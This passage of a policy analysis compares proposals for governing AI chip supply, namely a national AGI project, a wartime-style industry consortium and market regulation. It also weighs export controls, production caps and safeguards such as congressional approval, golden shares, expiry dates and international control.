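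Even Harris and Harris's ambitious plan leaves production private. Most of the specialists, including some inside the government, thought the government would be bad at running the project day to day. Under the plan, the government would supervise the project and pay for security, AI control and oversight, while private investors would pay for most of the rest and share the profits. More worryingly, the plan includes operations to disrupt Chinese AI projects, which would probably intensify the race.

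Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition* takes American production in the Second World War as a model. The War Production Board put business executives in charge, guaranteed orders and paid for new plants, which private contractors then ran. Factories made more than 190,000 aircraft in less than four years. The article is right that Roosevelt did not nationalise Detroit's factories, but the government owned many of the new plants. It also sent the army to take over a California aircraft factory during a strike in 1941, and the board stopped civilian car production in 1942. The wartime system therefore relied on state ownership and direct control as well as contracts.

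The article's second model is SEMATECH, a research group that 14 American chip companies set up in 1987. The Defense Department paid half of its $200 million annual budget, and the companies paid the rest. The article credits SEMATECH with the American chip industry's recovery by the early 1990s, although a trade agreement with Japan and competition from South Korea also weakened Japanese chipmakers.

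The proposed successor, a National AGI Consortium, would coordinate power supplies, shared computing and research that no single company has enough reason to fund. It could not sell AGI products. Companies would hold most of its board seats, which would limit the government's power but make it easier for the industry to direct public money to itself.

The R Street Institute favors broad taxes and regulations that apply to everyone instead of public stakes or profit-sharing partnerships. This approach avoids most conflicts of interest, but it does little about a company that gains from speed while others bear the risk, unless the regulations are strict enough to change its behavior.

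| | National project | Wartime partnership | Private markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Harris and Harris | Hamiltonian Journal | R Street Institute |
| Who would build AI | Companies, under government supervision | Companies, with public support | Companies |
| Who would pay | Investors, with public money for security and oversight | Companies and government | Investors |
| Approach to China | Delay it and stay ahead | Match its industrial effort | Compete through innovation |
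| Largest gap | May intensify the race | Companies could capture public money | Gives companies little reason to slow down |

None of these proposals is designed to reduce chip production. The closest precedent for a production cap is the 1942 ban on making civilian cars, which worked because the government wanted the factories for war production.

### Whether chip policy can act in time

One critic argues that chip policy will have little effect, whether powerful AI arrives soon or late. New fabs and power stations take years to build, so decisions made now cannot change where most chips are before 2028. If AI instead develops gradually, adding perhaps 1 to 5 per cent a year to economic growth, the countries that use it best will gain most. Chips and the services that run on them will also tend to go wherever customers pay most, despite export controls.

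Two specialists in chip policy replied that the critic had left out the years in between, roughly 2025 to 2035. One estimated that new controls on chip exports affect Chinese AI models after about two years, and new controls on chipmaking machines after about five. They also argued that chips are not interchangeable goods like oil, because so few companies can make them. A country with more chips, they added, can run more AI systems even if its rival's models are just as good.

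The critic then made several concessions:

- Soon and late are ends of a range, and policy could matter in the middle.
- Export controls probably do matter, partly because renting chips abroad is harder than the critic had assumed.
- The place of manufacture matters more than the critic had thought, because a buyer cannot fully check a finished chip for hidden weaknesses.

The critic still doubted that new factories would matter if powerful AI arrived by about 2030, and concluded that the whole question was very unclear.

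Harris and Harris partly agree, writing in April 2025 that if superintelligence arrived within about two years, the United States probably already had enough chips to train it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, but many forecasters now expect AGI within a decade. A decade is long enough for a new fab to matter, though perhaps not for a second attempt if the first fails.

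The critic's argument is much weaker against controls on existing factories. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power recently grew 4.6-fold in a year. If it did so again, chips less than a year old would make up 78 per cent of the total. A government that held back half of those chips would make the total 39 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been at the end of the year, without having to build any fabs. If the aim is to slow AI, timing is therefore a good reason to prefer caps or a compute reserve to new state-owned fabs.

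### What safeguards can fix

Requiring approval by Congress would address the objection that a president could take control of chips alone. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give an expert board binding authority over a government AGI project. The board would need a simple majority for decisions it can reverse and a larger majority for those it may not be able to reverse. A body that caps or stores chips could work the same way. Involving Congress would not prevent a race, because Congress might want one as much as the president does.

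Independent managers could keep politicians from interfering in individual orders, but their independence would need strong legal protection. In March 2025, Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission even though the law required a good reason. Voters would also have no direct way to punish independent managers for mistakes.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting even junior technical staff stop a training run, and requiring increasingly senior approval to extend the pause. That makes sense when the danger is an AI system getting out of control, but it would be risky in a chip reserve, where an official could use a "pause" to punish one company. A reserve could instead make it easy to delay everyone's chips but hard to single out one buyer. Outside auditors and whistleblower protection would help expose favouritism, though usually after the damage is done.

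Kim mentions non-voting shares, which would give citizens part of AI companies' profits, and golden shares, which would let governments veto decisions that threaten public safety. Non-voting shares limit political control but give the public a financial reason to oppose strict rules. A golden share removes that financial interest but keeps the political power, which the government used to keep a US Steel plant open. Putting the shares in a separate fund would further reduce the conflict of interest if the regulator were not responsible for the fund's returns.

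Expiry dates protect well against powers that outlast their purpose, but only if lawmakers are willing to let those powers lapse. The War Production Board closed in November 1945, and SEMATECH's board voted in 1994 to stop taking federal money. But the Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and is still in force. The *Hamiltonian Journal* article recommends that Congress renew the consortium every five years, but it also recommends spreading benefits across enough states to keep a coalition behind it. The beneficiaries would lobby for renewal whether or not the country still needed the consortium. An expiry date could also weaken a production cap, because companies might prepare extra capacity to use when the cap ended.

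Shared international control reduces the danger of racing the most, because each government can see what the others are making and no single government can direct the supply. It also makes political favours harder to arrange. Harris and Harris reject any deal that relies on trusting China, but would consider one that technology could verify. Shared control would be slower than national control, and a disagreement could leave chips in storage for months. Countries outside the group would still depend on decisions they had no part in. A right to buy chips on published terms would protect them better than a promise of fair treatment, although the group could later change the terms.
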